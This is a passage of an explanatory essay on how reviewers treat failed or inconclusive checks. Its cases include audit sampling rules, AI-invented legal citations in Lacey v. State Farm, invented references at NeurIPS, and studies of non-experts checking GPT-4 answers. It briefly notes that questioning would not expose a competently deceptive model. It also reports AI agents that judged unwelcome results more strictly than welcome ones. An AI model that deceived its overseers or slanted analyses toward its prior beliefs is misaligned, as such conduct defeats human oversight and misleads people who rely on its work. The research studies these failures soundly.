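Hendriks and colleagues concluded that International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers sampling, should be re-examined. Five years later, the UK's Financial Reporting Council adopted a version, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), that gives auditors little room to treat an error as isolated. It defines an anomaly as an error that is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) keeps that definition.

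Under the rule, an auditor may call an error an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances" and with "a high degree of certainty". The auditor must get that certainty from further audit work showing that the error does not affect the remaining items. In tests of account balances, auditors must project every other error. They still add any uncorrected amount from an anomaly to the projected total.

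Suppose the wrong invoice came from a temporary clerk who worked for one day. That could explain the error, but it is not yet evidence that the error is an anomaly. The auditor could check every invoice she entered, as the standard suggests when errors share a feature such as a location or a period. That would deal with her mistakes, but the auditor would still need evidence that the permanent staff did not make the same mistake.

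The standard also allows for discrepancies that don't affect what the auditor is testing. If a company records a payment under the wrong customer, the total that customers owe is unchanged, so the auditor may not need to count this as an error when testing that total. It could still matter elsewhere, for example in assessing the risk of fraud. The standard is stricter about inconclusive checks. If the documents for a sampled item are missing and there is no suitable alternative check, the auditor must count the item as an error.

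Firms differ in how freely they let auditors treat errors as isolated. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed sampling experts at six large firms, all of which generally required projection. One firm banned treating errors as anomalies. The expert at another said that its audit teams did so in less than half of the account tests that used sampling, and that they could make this decision without consulting anyone else. "Less than half" could still mean rarely, and the survey mainly concerned US standards, so it doesn't show that the firm was breaking the international rule.

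### Lacey v. State Farm

A legal brief from 2025 shows what can happen when the people responsible for AI-assisted work correct only the errors someone else found. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm, and her lawyers wanted to see documents the company said were confidential. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as a special master to handle the dispute. His sanctions order in the Central District of California (2025), and the papers attached to it, record what the lawyers changed and what they missed.

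On April 14 Wilner received a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. He looked up several and could not confirm two. One was a long quotation from *National Steel Products*, a real decision that did not contain those words. The other was *Booth v. Allstate*, which he could not find by citation or name. At about 4 p.m. he asked the lawyers to check both, and about two hours later they filed a revised brief.

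The lawyers replaced the false quotation with a real sentence from *National Steel Products*, though they gave the wrong page. They replaced *Booth* with an Arizona Supreme Court decision. An associate wrote that the two references had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen other errors remained, including *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, another case that the lawyers could not find when they finally looked, and words wrongly attributed to real decisions such as *Aetna* and *Lipton*. Wilner later counted about nine of the original 27 citations as wrong in some way.

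The errors came from an outline that Trent Copeland, a lawyer at one of the two firms representing Lacey, had prepared with three AI tools. Colleagues at the other firm, K&L Gates, worked the outline's citations into the first brief without knowing that AI had been used, and apparently nobody at either firm checked them before filing. By the time of the second brief, however, the lawyers knew of two failures.

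Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, said in a sworn statement that he had seen that the citation check had gone wrong but had been "confident that the issue was most likely limited" to what Wilner had identified. He thought formatting and submission problems were the most likely cause. After Wilner ordered an explanation, Keech looked up every citation and found that the problem was broader. Keech had a limited role and did not review the revised brief. He wrote the statement while facing possible sanctions, but Wilner said he had no reason to doubt the lawyers' sworn accounts.

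There had been real technical trouble that day, and an intermediate version of the brief had stray typing in the middle of the *National Steel Products* quotation. But a formatting fault can't produce a long quotation that happens to support the client's argument, so it did not explain the failure. The lawyers could also have tested the explanation easily by looking up five of the 25 citations that Wilner had not questioned. About six of the 25 had errors, so a random five would have given them a 78% chance of finding another one.

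Wilner threw out the briefs, refused Lacey's request for the documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst of their failings. The lawyers pointed out that several of the false citations stated the law correctly. Wilner called this a "pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". He had found the authorities persuasive enough to look them up, and wrote that he had nearly included them in an order. Readers rely on citations to check whether a statement of the law is correct, so getting the law right does not make up for a false citation.

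### Invented references in accepted papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, faced a similar question in January 2026. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had searched papers from the 2025 conference for invented references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 of them in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero checked 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found invented references in 51. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports at least 53 affected papers.

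GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and another conference, ICLR, had hired it to check submissions. But anyone can look up a listed reference, and the company told Goldman that a member of its staff had confirmed each one by hand. Some of the references were real papers with altered titles or extra authors. Others did not exist, and a few listed authors such as "John Smith" and "Jane Doe".

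At least three reviewers had read each paper, and the organisers had told them to flag invented references. The reviewers may not have looked any up. The NeurIPS board came closer to explaining the failures away, because it knew about them. It told Goldman that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, it suggested, authors might have given a language model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference.

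The board's statement is true, and the board added that determining the implications would take much more effort. But it offered an innocent explanation without announcing any test of it. The 1.1% is the share of papers affected, so it doesn't measure the quality of those papers. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a statistics blog post that takes its sarcastic title from the board's position, raises the question of what a reader can conclude about the rest of such a paper. The preprint site arXiv is stricter and penalises authors for invented references.

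GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that around half of the affected papers were probably AI-generated or written with heavy use of AI. Whether this suggests a shared cause depends on how common such papers were at the conference. If they made up 10% of all accepted papers, invented references were nine times as common among them as among the rest, but if they made up half, invented references were equally common in both groups. Software that detects AI writing also makes mistakes, and heavy use of AI does not mean that a paper's results are wrong.

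At ICLR 2026, a reviewer found several invented references in "BrainMIND", a paper about mapping brain activity, and recommended rejecting it. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* recounts that the authors revised the paper and its references, but further errors emerged and they withdrew it. This one case can't show how often invented references are a sign of further errors, because a paper whose authors corrected one reference without further trouble would be unlikely to make the news.

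### When errors share a cause

What an invented reference implies about the rest of a document depends on what produced it and what else came from the same process.

| How the invented reference arose | What else is in doubt | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A model garbled the details of a paper the author had read | Other references that the model formatted | Ask for the paper and see whether it supports the sentence |
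| A model supplied sources the author never read | Every claim that relies on those sources | Look up the remaining sources |
| An AI agent did the research and wrote the paper | The results as well as the references | Trace the results back to the experiments |

The NeurIPS board's example belongs in the first row. If the formatting explanation is correct, the author should be able to produce the real paper, and that paper should support the sentence that cites it. The citation would then need correcting, but the claim it supports would not change. An author who can't identify the paper may only have forgotten it, but the formatting explanation has still failed its test. In *Lacey*, the lawyers treated second-row errors as if they belonged in the first row.

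A missing check can also be the shared cause of several errors. If a published paper contains an invented reference, either nobody looked it up or nobody acted on the result. The other references probably went through the same process, so human mistakes in them are likely to have survived too. Copeland could not say whether some of the errors in his outline came from the AI tools or from his own copying. The source of the errors made little difference to a reader of the brief, because nobody had checked for either kind.

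Errors can share a cause without resembling each other. If a model gets one answer in 60 wrong, and a different thing goes wrong each time, every error will look like a one-off. The reviewer should still expect about 100 errors in 6,000 answers, because the same unreliable process produced all of them. Treating an error as isolated is therefore harder to justify in a large batch of output from one AI system than in a report with twenty contributors. It can still be justified, for example if the errors all come from one damaged input file and the reviewer has checked everything that used the file and a sample of the rest.

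Even a weak link between invented references and wrong results can matter. Suppose 5% of papers have seriously wrong results and the threshold for rejection is about 9%, as in the earlier example. If invented references are about twice as common in papers with wrong results as in sound ones, finding one raises the chance of wrong results above 9%. If they are equally common in both, the chance stays at 5% and the reviewer only needs to have the references corrected. GPTZero's figures don't show which case is closer to the truth, because the company checked the papers' references but not their results.

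A reviewer who can't trace the cause can check more of the work at random. If a third of the references are wrong, as in the *Lacey* brief, a reviewer who looks up ten more has less than a 2% chance of finding no errors. If only 5% are wrong, that chance is 60%, so ten clean lookups are good evidence against widespread invention but not against a few more bad references. They are much weaker evidence about the experiments, which the reviewer would have to check separately.

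## Counting the absence of contradiction as support

Reviewers sometimes try and fail to confirm a claim, find no evidence against it either, and become more confident that it is true. They assume, without checking, that they found no error because there was none, but their search may have been unable to find one.

### When finding nothing is evidence

A fruitless search is evidence for a claim only if the search would probably have exposed an error in a false one. Call that probability d, and suppose the search never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives

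odds of error after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − d)

For an answer that starts with a 25% chance of being wrong, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the search would expose an error (d) | Chance of error after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 3% |

The search must be able to expose at least 70% of errors to bring that 25% down to the 9% threshold from the earlier examples.

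The value of d depends on the error as well as the search, since a few random lookups are more likely to expose widespread invention than to catch one or two bad references. It also depends on who is searching. A lawyer might spot a misapplied rule of evidence in a minute, while someone without legal training could read for an afternoon and miss it. The long search can feel thorough to that reader even though d is close to zero.

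### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in this position. They gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants judged GPT-4's answers, 36 of which were right and 12 wrong, and knew only that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

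For each question, participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They moved it again after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they could not use AI tools. Half of them also received six research prompts per question, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing anything from GPT-4.

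| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and web research | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer, its research prompts and web research | 73% |
| People with web research only (10 people) | 73% |

The participants who saw GPT-4's answers each did up to 16 hours of research and scored no better than they would have by accepting all of them. On average, the research made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

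A reviewer can be justified in becoming somewhat more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure of each answer, and searching exposes one in ten wrong answers. Out of ten wrong answers, nine survive the search, and the reviewer should then be 77% sure of each. But confidence in the exposed answer falls to zero, so the average across all ten drops from 75% to 69%. If reviewers correctly judge how likely a search is to expose a wrong answer, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers or, if it is useless, leave it unchanged. (The study averaged log odds instead of percentages, but the rule holds for both.) Average confidence in the wrong answers rose, so the participants probably overestimated how likely their searches were to expose errors. But the study had only 12 wrong answers, and the available web pages may have happened to be misleading on several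 of them.

Participants' written reasons support the first interpretation. Recchia and colleagues found that people often became more confident in GPT-4 when their research turned up nothing that specifically contradicted it. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing that "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and felt able to call it 100% certain.

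A third participant admitted that the research had not come close to settling a legal question, and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The participant's reason was that the AI is usually correct. That is a good reason to lean towards its answer, but the participant had it before starting the research, so it can't justify more confidence afterwards.

Participants may also have counted irrelevant confirmations as support. A wrong answer from a language model usually contains many true statements, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of them. For example, one Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. In one of its research prompts, GPT-4 suggested checking whether the opening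 words meant "At the funeral, I". Both options began with those words, so confirming their meaning couldn't help a participant tell which option was right.

The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They may be right, but their results don't distinguish it from a simpler mistake, in which people search fairly and then overestimate how much a fruitless search proves. The two could need different remedies, because a biased searcher needs a reason to look for contrary evidence, while someone who overrates a fair search needs to know how often such searches fail.

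### Pay, prompts and people without AI

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that all participants earned $17.50 per question, and that the 39 people in the second of two waves could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Their confidence in wrong answers still rose. The researchers had told the 67 people in the first wave to spend any leftover time verifying more claims in the AI's answer, which could have produced more irrelevant confirmations, but they dropped that instruction before the second wave.

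The research prompts were not much help. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert judged which of its six prompts would probably lead a non-expert to the correct answer. Every question had at least one such prompt, but on average only 39% of the prompts qualified, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had labelled high priority. In the first wave, people with the prompts did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%), and in the second wave there was no clear difference. Someone could easily spend 20 minutes working through prompts that would not expose the error, and one participant reasoned that an answer must be right if none of the prompts turned up a problem with it.

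The scores of the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers show that people could find the truth through web research in many cases. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, although two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison can't show that seeing an AI's answer makes people worse at research.

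An independent search could help a reviewer identify which of GPT-4's answers need more evidence. Suppose the reviewer's research alone is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on about 62% of questions, and GPT-4 would be wrong on only 11% of those. Where they disagreed, it would be wrong 47% of the time. A reviewer who always sided with GPT-4 would still score 75%, but would know which answers to hold until there was more evidence. The real benefit would be smaller, because hard questions probably mislead both. It also depends on the reviewer's research being independent, which is difficult after reading a fluent argument for one side.

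Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested simple forms of help with non-experts judging two-option questions in subjects that take years to learn. The effect might be weaker with expert judges, easier checks or better methods of oversight. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would be right more often on questions like these, so deferring to it would be more accurate, and its remaining errors could be harder for a non-expert to find.

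### Looking for contradictions in the model's own answers

A reviewer without outside sources can still question the model and see whether it contradicts itself. The same team had tried this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who each answered four questions from the same subjects, without using the web, after chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model scored 75% when asked directly, while people who had chatted with it scored 69%. A second group first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. This group was also more accurate than the first on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

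In 72 conversations, participants reached the correct answer even though the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer. In 40 others, participants got contradictory statements from it, pieced the answer together from separate facts, or both. The instructions had encouraged them to reset the conversation and ask the same thing in a different way, because the model tended to repeat its earlier mistakes within a conversation.

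This kind of questioning works only if wrong answers tend to be inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues point out that it would fail against a model that deceived competently or held a consistent but mistaken view. With such a model, d would be near zero however long the reviewer kept asking, and consistent answers would be no evidence of truth. Newer models may be more consistent for good reasons, such as knowing more, so a reviewer can't assume that questioning that exposed GPT-3.5's errors will expose theirs.

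In an earlier study from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had contributed. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and analysed 399 cases in which people had answered questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

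The new analysis suggests that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A pair working this way can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone detecting an error. If a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the answers of a model that is right on 75% of the rest, the pair will score 80%. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

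People probably asked the model more about questions they found hard, so the transcripts don't prove that questioning it was useless. The pattern also did not appear in Bowman and colleagues' other task, which involved questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Participants could rarely have known those answers already, so something other than prior knowledge must explain their success. But a high team score is not enough to show that people can tell when a model is wrong.

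### Measuring doubt and checking separately

To find out whether people explain away an inconclusive check, researchers need to know whether those people doubted the AI's answer, whether they tried to resolve their doubts, and what they did in the end. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* classifies 18 studies of reliance on AI. Six also covered checking and two covered scepticism, but none covered all three. The review also distinguishes attempting a check from succeeding at one, which would be useful to a reviewer who has spent 20 minutes on an evidence-law question and found nothing.

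In one study in the review, an intervention that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements. A researcher who measured only scepticism would have called it a success, which suggests why it matters to measure each step. The participants may not have explained anything away, since people can doubt AI in general without noticing a problem with a particular answer.

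Survey answers about errors people noticed depend on memory and honesty. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two-thirds said they had encountered hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. Asked how such experiences affected their trust, 49% of respondents said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said a lot. Unchanged trust can be reasonable in someone who expected errors from the start, so the 49% does not measure how many people excused the errors they saw.

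The survey also shows how hard it is to learn from unnoticed errors. Of the users who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by poor content. A false statement in a well-written answer would not have stood out this way. Eighteen percent of users said they had never experienced a hallucination, but a person who never checks could truthfully say the same. One participant acknowledged that hallucinations could go unnoticed: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

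### Referees who cannot verify a result

Journal referees often can't confirm what they review because they seldom have time to repeat an experiment. An approving report usually means that they read the paper and found no decisive objection. Its strength as evidence depends on how often referees find the problems in a paper.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They broke each review into separate criticisms and found that one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the criticisms another had made. If a referee had the same chance of finding a serious flaw, three independent referees would all miss it about 41% of the time. A paper with a 25% chance of containing the flaw before review would still have a 12% chance after three clean reviews.

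The estimate is crude because some of the criticisms were minor or mistaken, editors often choose referees for their different expertise, and a fatal flaw may be easier to spot than a debatable choice of method. But reviewers miss much of what other reviewers see. Kim and colleagues also describe two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Using several AI reviewers might not help much, because their criticisms overlapped far more than human reviewers' did.

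### The refereeing of the Kepler proof

In a well-known case, referees tried and failed to verify a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof with about 250 pages of argument and three gigabytes of computer code and data. An earlier published proof by another mathematician had contained errors, so the *Annals of Mathematics* took the unusual step of appointing 12 referees.

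According to Szpiro's *Proving the Proof* (2006), the referees of Hales's proof could not inspect all the code, so they tested it for consistency, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the programs. They also held seminars on the proof that ran for whole academic years. In July 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was sound but could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". Plus Magazine quotes MacPherson as saying "We failed" about the journal's attempt to verify the proof completely.

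*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the editors' foreword to the full proof, which says the specific assertions the referees examined were "essentially correct in every case tested". A flawed approach would probably have failed some of those tests, so the referees had good grounds for their confidence. But a single wrong step can invalidate a proof, and testing a sample is a poor way to rule one out. Suppose the referees had picked 300 of the proof's roughly 100,000 inequalities at random and found every one correct. By the auditors' rule for a clean sample, up to 1% of the inequalities, or about 1,000, could still have been wrong.

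The referees reported both their confidence in the proof and their failure to finish checking it, so the editors knew the check was inconclusive when they decided to publish. According to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), the editors also issued a policy stating that the computer part of such proofs "may not be checked line-by-line". Readers therefore had a warning that acceptance meant less than usual. Nobody explained away the unfinished check by claiming that the referees' exhaustion was evidence for the proof.

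Hales was not satisfied either, and set out to have a computer check every logical step. The project took about 20 person-years and finished in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the theorem is true and that the team corrected hundreds of small errors in the original proof. The most significant error was in the proof of a step called the main estimate. The team had earlier found an incomplete argument about that step while preparing a more detailed version of the proof, and published a repair in 2009.

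The referees were therefore right about the theorem, but 12 experts had checked the proof for years, found no errors and missed a gap. The computer verified a substantially rewritten proof, so nobody has formally checked the 1998 version. An AI-written proof can also be hard to referee because of its length, but referees may be able to run a formal version through a proof checker, which would almost certainly reject a wrong proof. They would still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they care about.

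### How colleagues received Stapel's data

The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for years without any reviewer stopping him. Willem Levelt, who chaired the investigation, wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist* that the investigators had examined all 137 of Stapel's publications for their final report. They found 55 fraudulent papers and serious evidence of fraud in another ten. They reported that almost nobody who had worked on or reviewed the papers had remarked on the many oddities in them.

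Some people had noticed problems with Stapel's data, though. Behind the Black's *An investigation has concluded that a fired Dutch researcher falsified data*, a blog post relaying press coverage of the report, says the fabrications were not very sophisticated and many datasets contained improbably large effects. Colleagues who failed to replicate his results tended to blame themselves. They also called his data too good to be true, which the report describes as "a heartfelt compliment to his skill and creativity".

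A colleague who can't replicate a result and concludes that the fault is their own has blamed the check, much like a doctor who overrides an alert. If the colleague doesn't report the failure, the next person to look for evidence against Stapel's work won't find it, and may take its absence as a good sign. Several people who each excuse one failed replication in this way can leave a record with no contradictions in it.

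Reviewers had a different reason to overlook problems. The report, as quoted by BioEdge, found that they often favoured an "interesting, elegant, concise and compelling story", possibly at the expense of scientific care. Real data usually contain results that don't fit. If a reviewer asks the author to leave them out, later readers see a consistent paper without the evidence that could have counted against its claim.

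Critics thought the report was unfair to the field. Univers' *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"* argues that the oddities are easier to see in hindsight, and that reviewers at the time were judging the work of a star with an unblemished reputation. It adds that reviewers in other fields rarely catch fraud. One paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* included a family tree in which a 17-year-old father had children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4. Hindsight is a fair reason not to blame individual reviewers, and a good reputation can justify a lower initial estimate of the chance of fraud. But if reviewers miss a father who was nine when his first child was born, their approval is weak evidence in any field that a paper's data are real.

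### Opposite conclusions that pass review

AI systems can now produce large numbers of analyses that look sound to a reviewer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different beliefs. One question was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Short descriptions told some agents that they were researchers who believed it does, and others that they were researchers who believed the opposite. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

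The agents tended to find what they believed. For a one-point increase in the share of immigrants, agents with opposing views gave estimates of the change in welfare support that differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human researchers with opposing views differed by 2.8 points on the same data. The agents also disagreed about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. When the researchers scrambled the immigration data so that no real relationship remained, the two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points.

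Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then examined 40 of the reports, without knowing that AI agents had written them. They saw a structured summary of each analysis, including which people it covered, what it measured and which model it used. They judged whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Three reviewers judged each report, and 31 of the 40 (78%) passed with at least two of them. An AI reviewer passed 137 of all 160 reports (86%).

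Miao and colleagues conclude that most of the analyses were defensible and that the danger lies in choosing which one to report. There is a good case for this. In the agents' trials on the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed the AI review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The result depended heavily on whether the analyst counted immigrants already living in a country or new arrivals. Counting existing immigrants favoured the conclusion that immigration reduces support for welfare, and counting new arrivals favoured the opposite. These are slightly different questions, and it is not a mistake to ask either one. The AI reviewer also passed analyses on both sides at similar rates, so neither side seems to have used worse methods.

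The human reviews support that conclusion less strongly than the 78% suggests. On average, each reviewer passed 69% of the reports. If reviewers had passed 69% at random, about 77% of reports would have passed with at least two of three reviewers, which is close to the actual 78%. The study's agreement score of 0.30 implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time, compared with 57% by chance. These calculations are rough, because there were only 40 reports and agreement is hard to measure when most items pass.

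Verdicts like these could mean that nearly all the analyses were sound and the objections were matters of taste, or that reviewers can't tell a sound analysis from a flawed one by reading a summary. To find out which, researchers would have to mix in analyses with known serious errors and see how many the reviewers caught. The summaries resembled the descriptions in typical published papers, so the second possibility would be a problem for ordinary peer review too.

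On either reading, passing review is little help in deciding which conclusion to believe. If an analysis showing that immigration reduces support for welfare is as likely to pass as one showing that it increases support, then one of them passing does not change the odds between them. The reviewers' task was to look for major errors, so a reader who treats their approval as support for the finding would be drawing a conclusion that the reviewers never reached.

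In their logs, two agents with opposite beliefs responded differently to nearly the same negative result from a simple model. The agent that expected the result treated it as evidence. The other wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning differences between countries that could distort the result, and went on to compare each country with itself over time. The objection was sensible and the agent followed it up, but the first agent had the same reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who saw only one of the final reports could not have known that the analyst had judged unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones.

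To make such choices visible, Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with many other acceptable analyses of the same data. They define an m-value, which works like a p-value but varies the analysis instead of the data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If only 1% of acceptable analyses give a result as low as the reported one, its m-value is 0.02. The researchers found that 13.5% of the human teams' immigration analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected from typical draws from the agents' analyses. Among the statistically significant human results, the share was 40%. Building the comparison set cost about $100, so a reviewer could realistically run this check, which a selectively reported result might fail.

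A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, which is a reason to ask how the analyst arrived at it, but it does not show that the result is wrong. If most agents overlooked an important source of bias, the one analyst who dealt with it properly would also get a low m-value, and a reviewer would have to examine the analysis itself to discover that the analyst was right.

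## Why rejecting costs the reviewer more than accepting

A reviewer who rejects work usually faces trouble immediately, because the author objects, the deadline slips, and the reviewer has to prove that something is wrong. If the reviewer wrongly accepts the work, they may never hear of it again, and the people harmed by the mistake, such as investors or patients, had no part in the review. So even reviewers who know how to test an innocent explanation for a failed check can have personal reasons to accept it untested.

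### The reviewer's own threshold

The right threshold for rejecting work accounts for the harm each mistake does to everyone. In the earlier example, accepting bad work did ten units of harm and rejecting good work did one, so the threshold was about 9%. Suppose the reviewer suffers all the harm from rejecting good work, but suffers the harm from accepting bad work only if someone later finds the error and traces it to the review. If the probability of that is d, the reviewer's personal threshold is 1/(1 + 10d).

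Rejecting work can be a burden even when the work is bad, because the reviewer has to document the problem and argue about it. If every rejection adds one unit to the reviewer's burden, the personal threshold becomes 2/(1 + 10d).

| Chance that someone traces a wrong acceptance to the reviewer (d) | Personal threshold | Personal threshold if every rejection costs one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 18% |
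| 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |

The extra effort is a real burden, so the right threshold should also account for it, and would then be 18%. The rest of the rise down each column comes from harm to other people.

After one failed check, an output in the earlier example had a 32% chance of being wrong. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the reviewer's personal threshold is 33%, so accepting is slightly better for the reviewer. This reviewer would lose 90 units by accepting all 140 outputs that failed and 95 by rejecting them all. Everyone together would lose 450 units if the outputs were accepted and 95 if they were rejected. In the case in the bottom right corner of the table, no amount of evidence would make rejecting better for the reviewer.

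Few reviewers are likely to calculate these costs. More probably, a reviewer who would rather not reject the work is easily satisfied with a reason to accept it. Xu and Yang summarise an interview study in which auditors who noticed something odd tried out interpretations until they found a plausible one. A reviewer who works this way and hopes for an innocent explanation will probably try innocent ones first.

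*Counting the Bandages* includes a model of checking in which a missed error costs time later, often someone else's. A reviewer who minimises total time lets errors through at a rate of

κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the time a missed error costs later, and R is the time it takes to repair one. (If the drafts contain fewer errors than that, checking them isn't worth the time.) With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the rate is 0.85%. A reviewer who counts only a tenth of the later cost, or 60 minutes, would let errors through at a rate of 10%. A reviewer who counts only a hundredth, or 6 minutes, would find that repairing an error takes longer than the error seems to be worth. That reviewer has a motive to excuse an error even after finding it.

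The same paper tested an AI reviewer whose prompt stated the costs of checking and of missing an error. As the stated error rate of the drafts rose, the reviewer switched from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything, near the rate at which checking and not checking would cost the same on average. This suggests that whoever sets an AI reviewer's costs also determines how much it checks, though the experiment doesn't show how people behave.

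### Marking auditors down for fruitless doubts

Auditing standards require auditors to follow up signs of a misstatement. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how supervisors rate staff who do this. They kept the staff member's judgements and actions the same and varied only whether the extra work uncovered a misstatement. Supervisors gave significantly lower ratings when it did not. Schaefer and Brazel, two of the researchers, report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the penalty remained even when the supervisor had approved the extra work.

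*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism: A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation* found the penalty again in 2019. The replication team thought it might arise partly because extra testing takes an audit over budget, but their attempted remedy did not work. According to a working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, the two studies together found that supervisors did not reward fruitless doubts even when the auditor had explained the overrun in the budget file; junior auditors expect this treatment.

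Rating people by outcome can penalise the right decision most of the time. In the earlier example, a reviewer who could not run a second check was right to reject all 140 outputs that failed. But 95 of those outputs were sound, so a supervisor who judged each rejection only by its outcome would mark the reviewer down about two times in three. Auditors may face worse odds, because large misstatements are rare. The working paper cites a study of 160 audit samples in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. In the paper's own experiment, 26% of the auditors had never found a material misstatement.

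Supervisors have some excuse for judging doubts by their outcomes. They can see a budget overrun more easily than they can judge whether a doubt was reasonable. Outcomes over many cases are also some evidence of judgement, since an auditor who raises dozens of doubts and never finds anything may be too suspicious. But a single outcome is very little evidence, and the supervisors in the 2016 experiment had the same information about the staff member's judgement whatever the outcome.

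Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also asked 112 audit seniors to imagine that they had questioned a client's depreciation figures, found nothing wrong, gone over budget and annoyed the client. Half read that their manager had rated this work "Met Expectations", and half read "Exceeded Expectations". All then reviewed the client's sales, which had supposedly grown by 9% while other measures, such as the number of customers and employees, had fallen. The table shows how many of the 110 seniors in the final analysis wanted more work on the sales figure.

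| Fall in customers and similar measures | Wanted more work, after "Met Expectations" | Wanted more work, after "Exceeded Expectations" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 45% |
| 21% | 50% | 53% |
| 41% | 70% | 44% |

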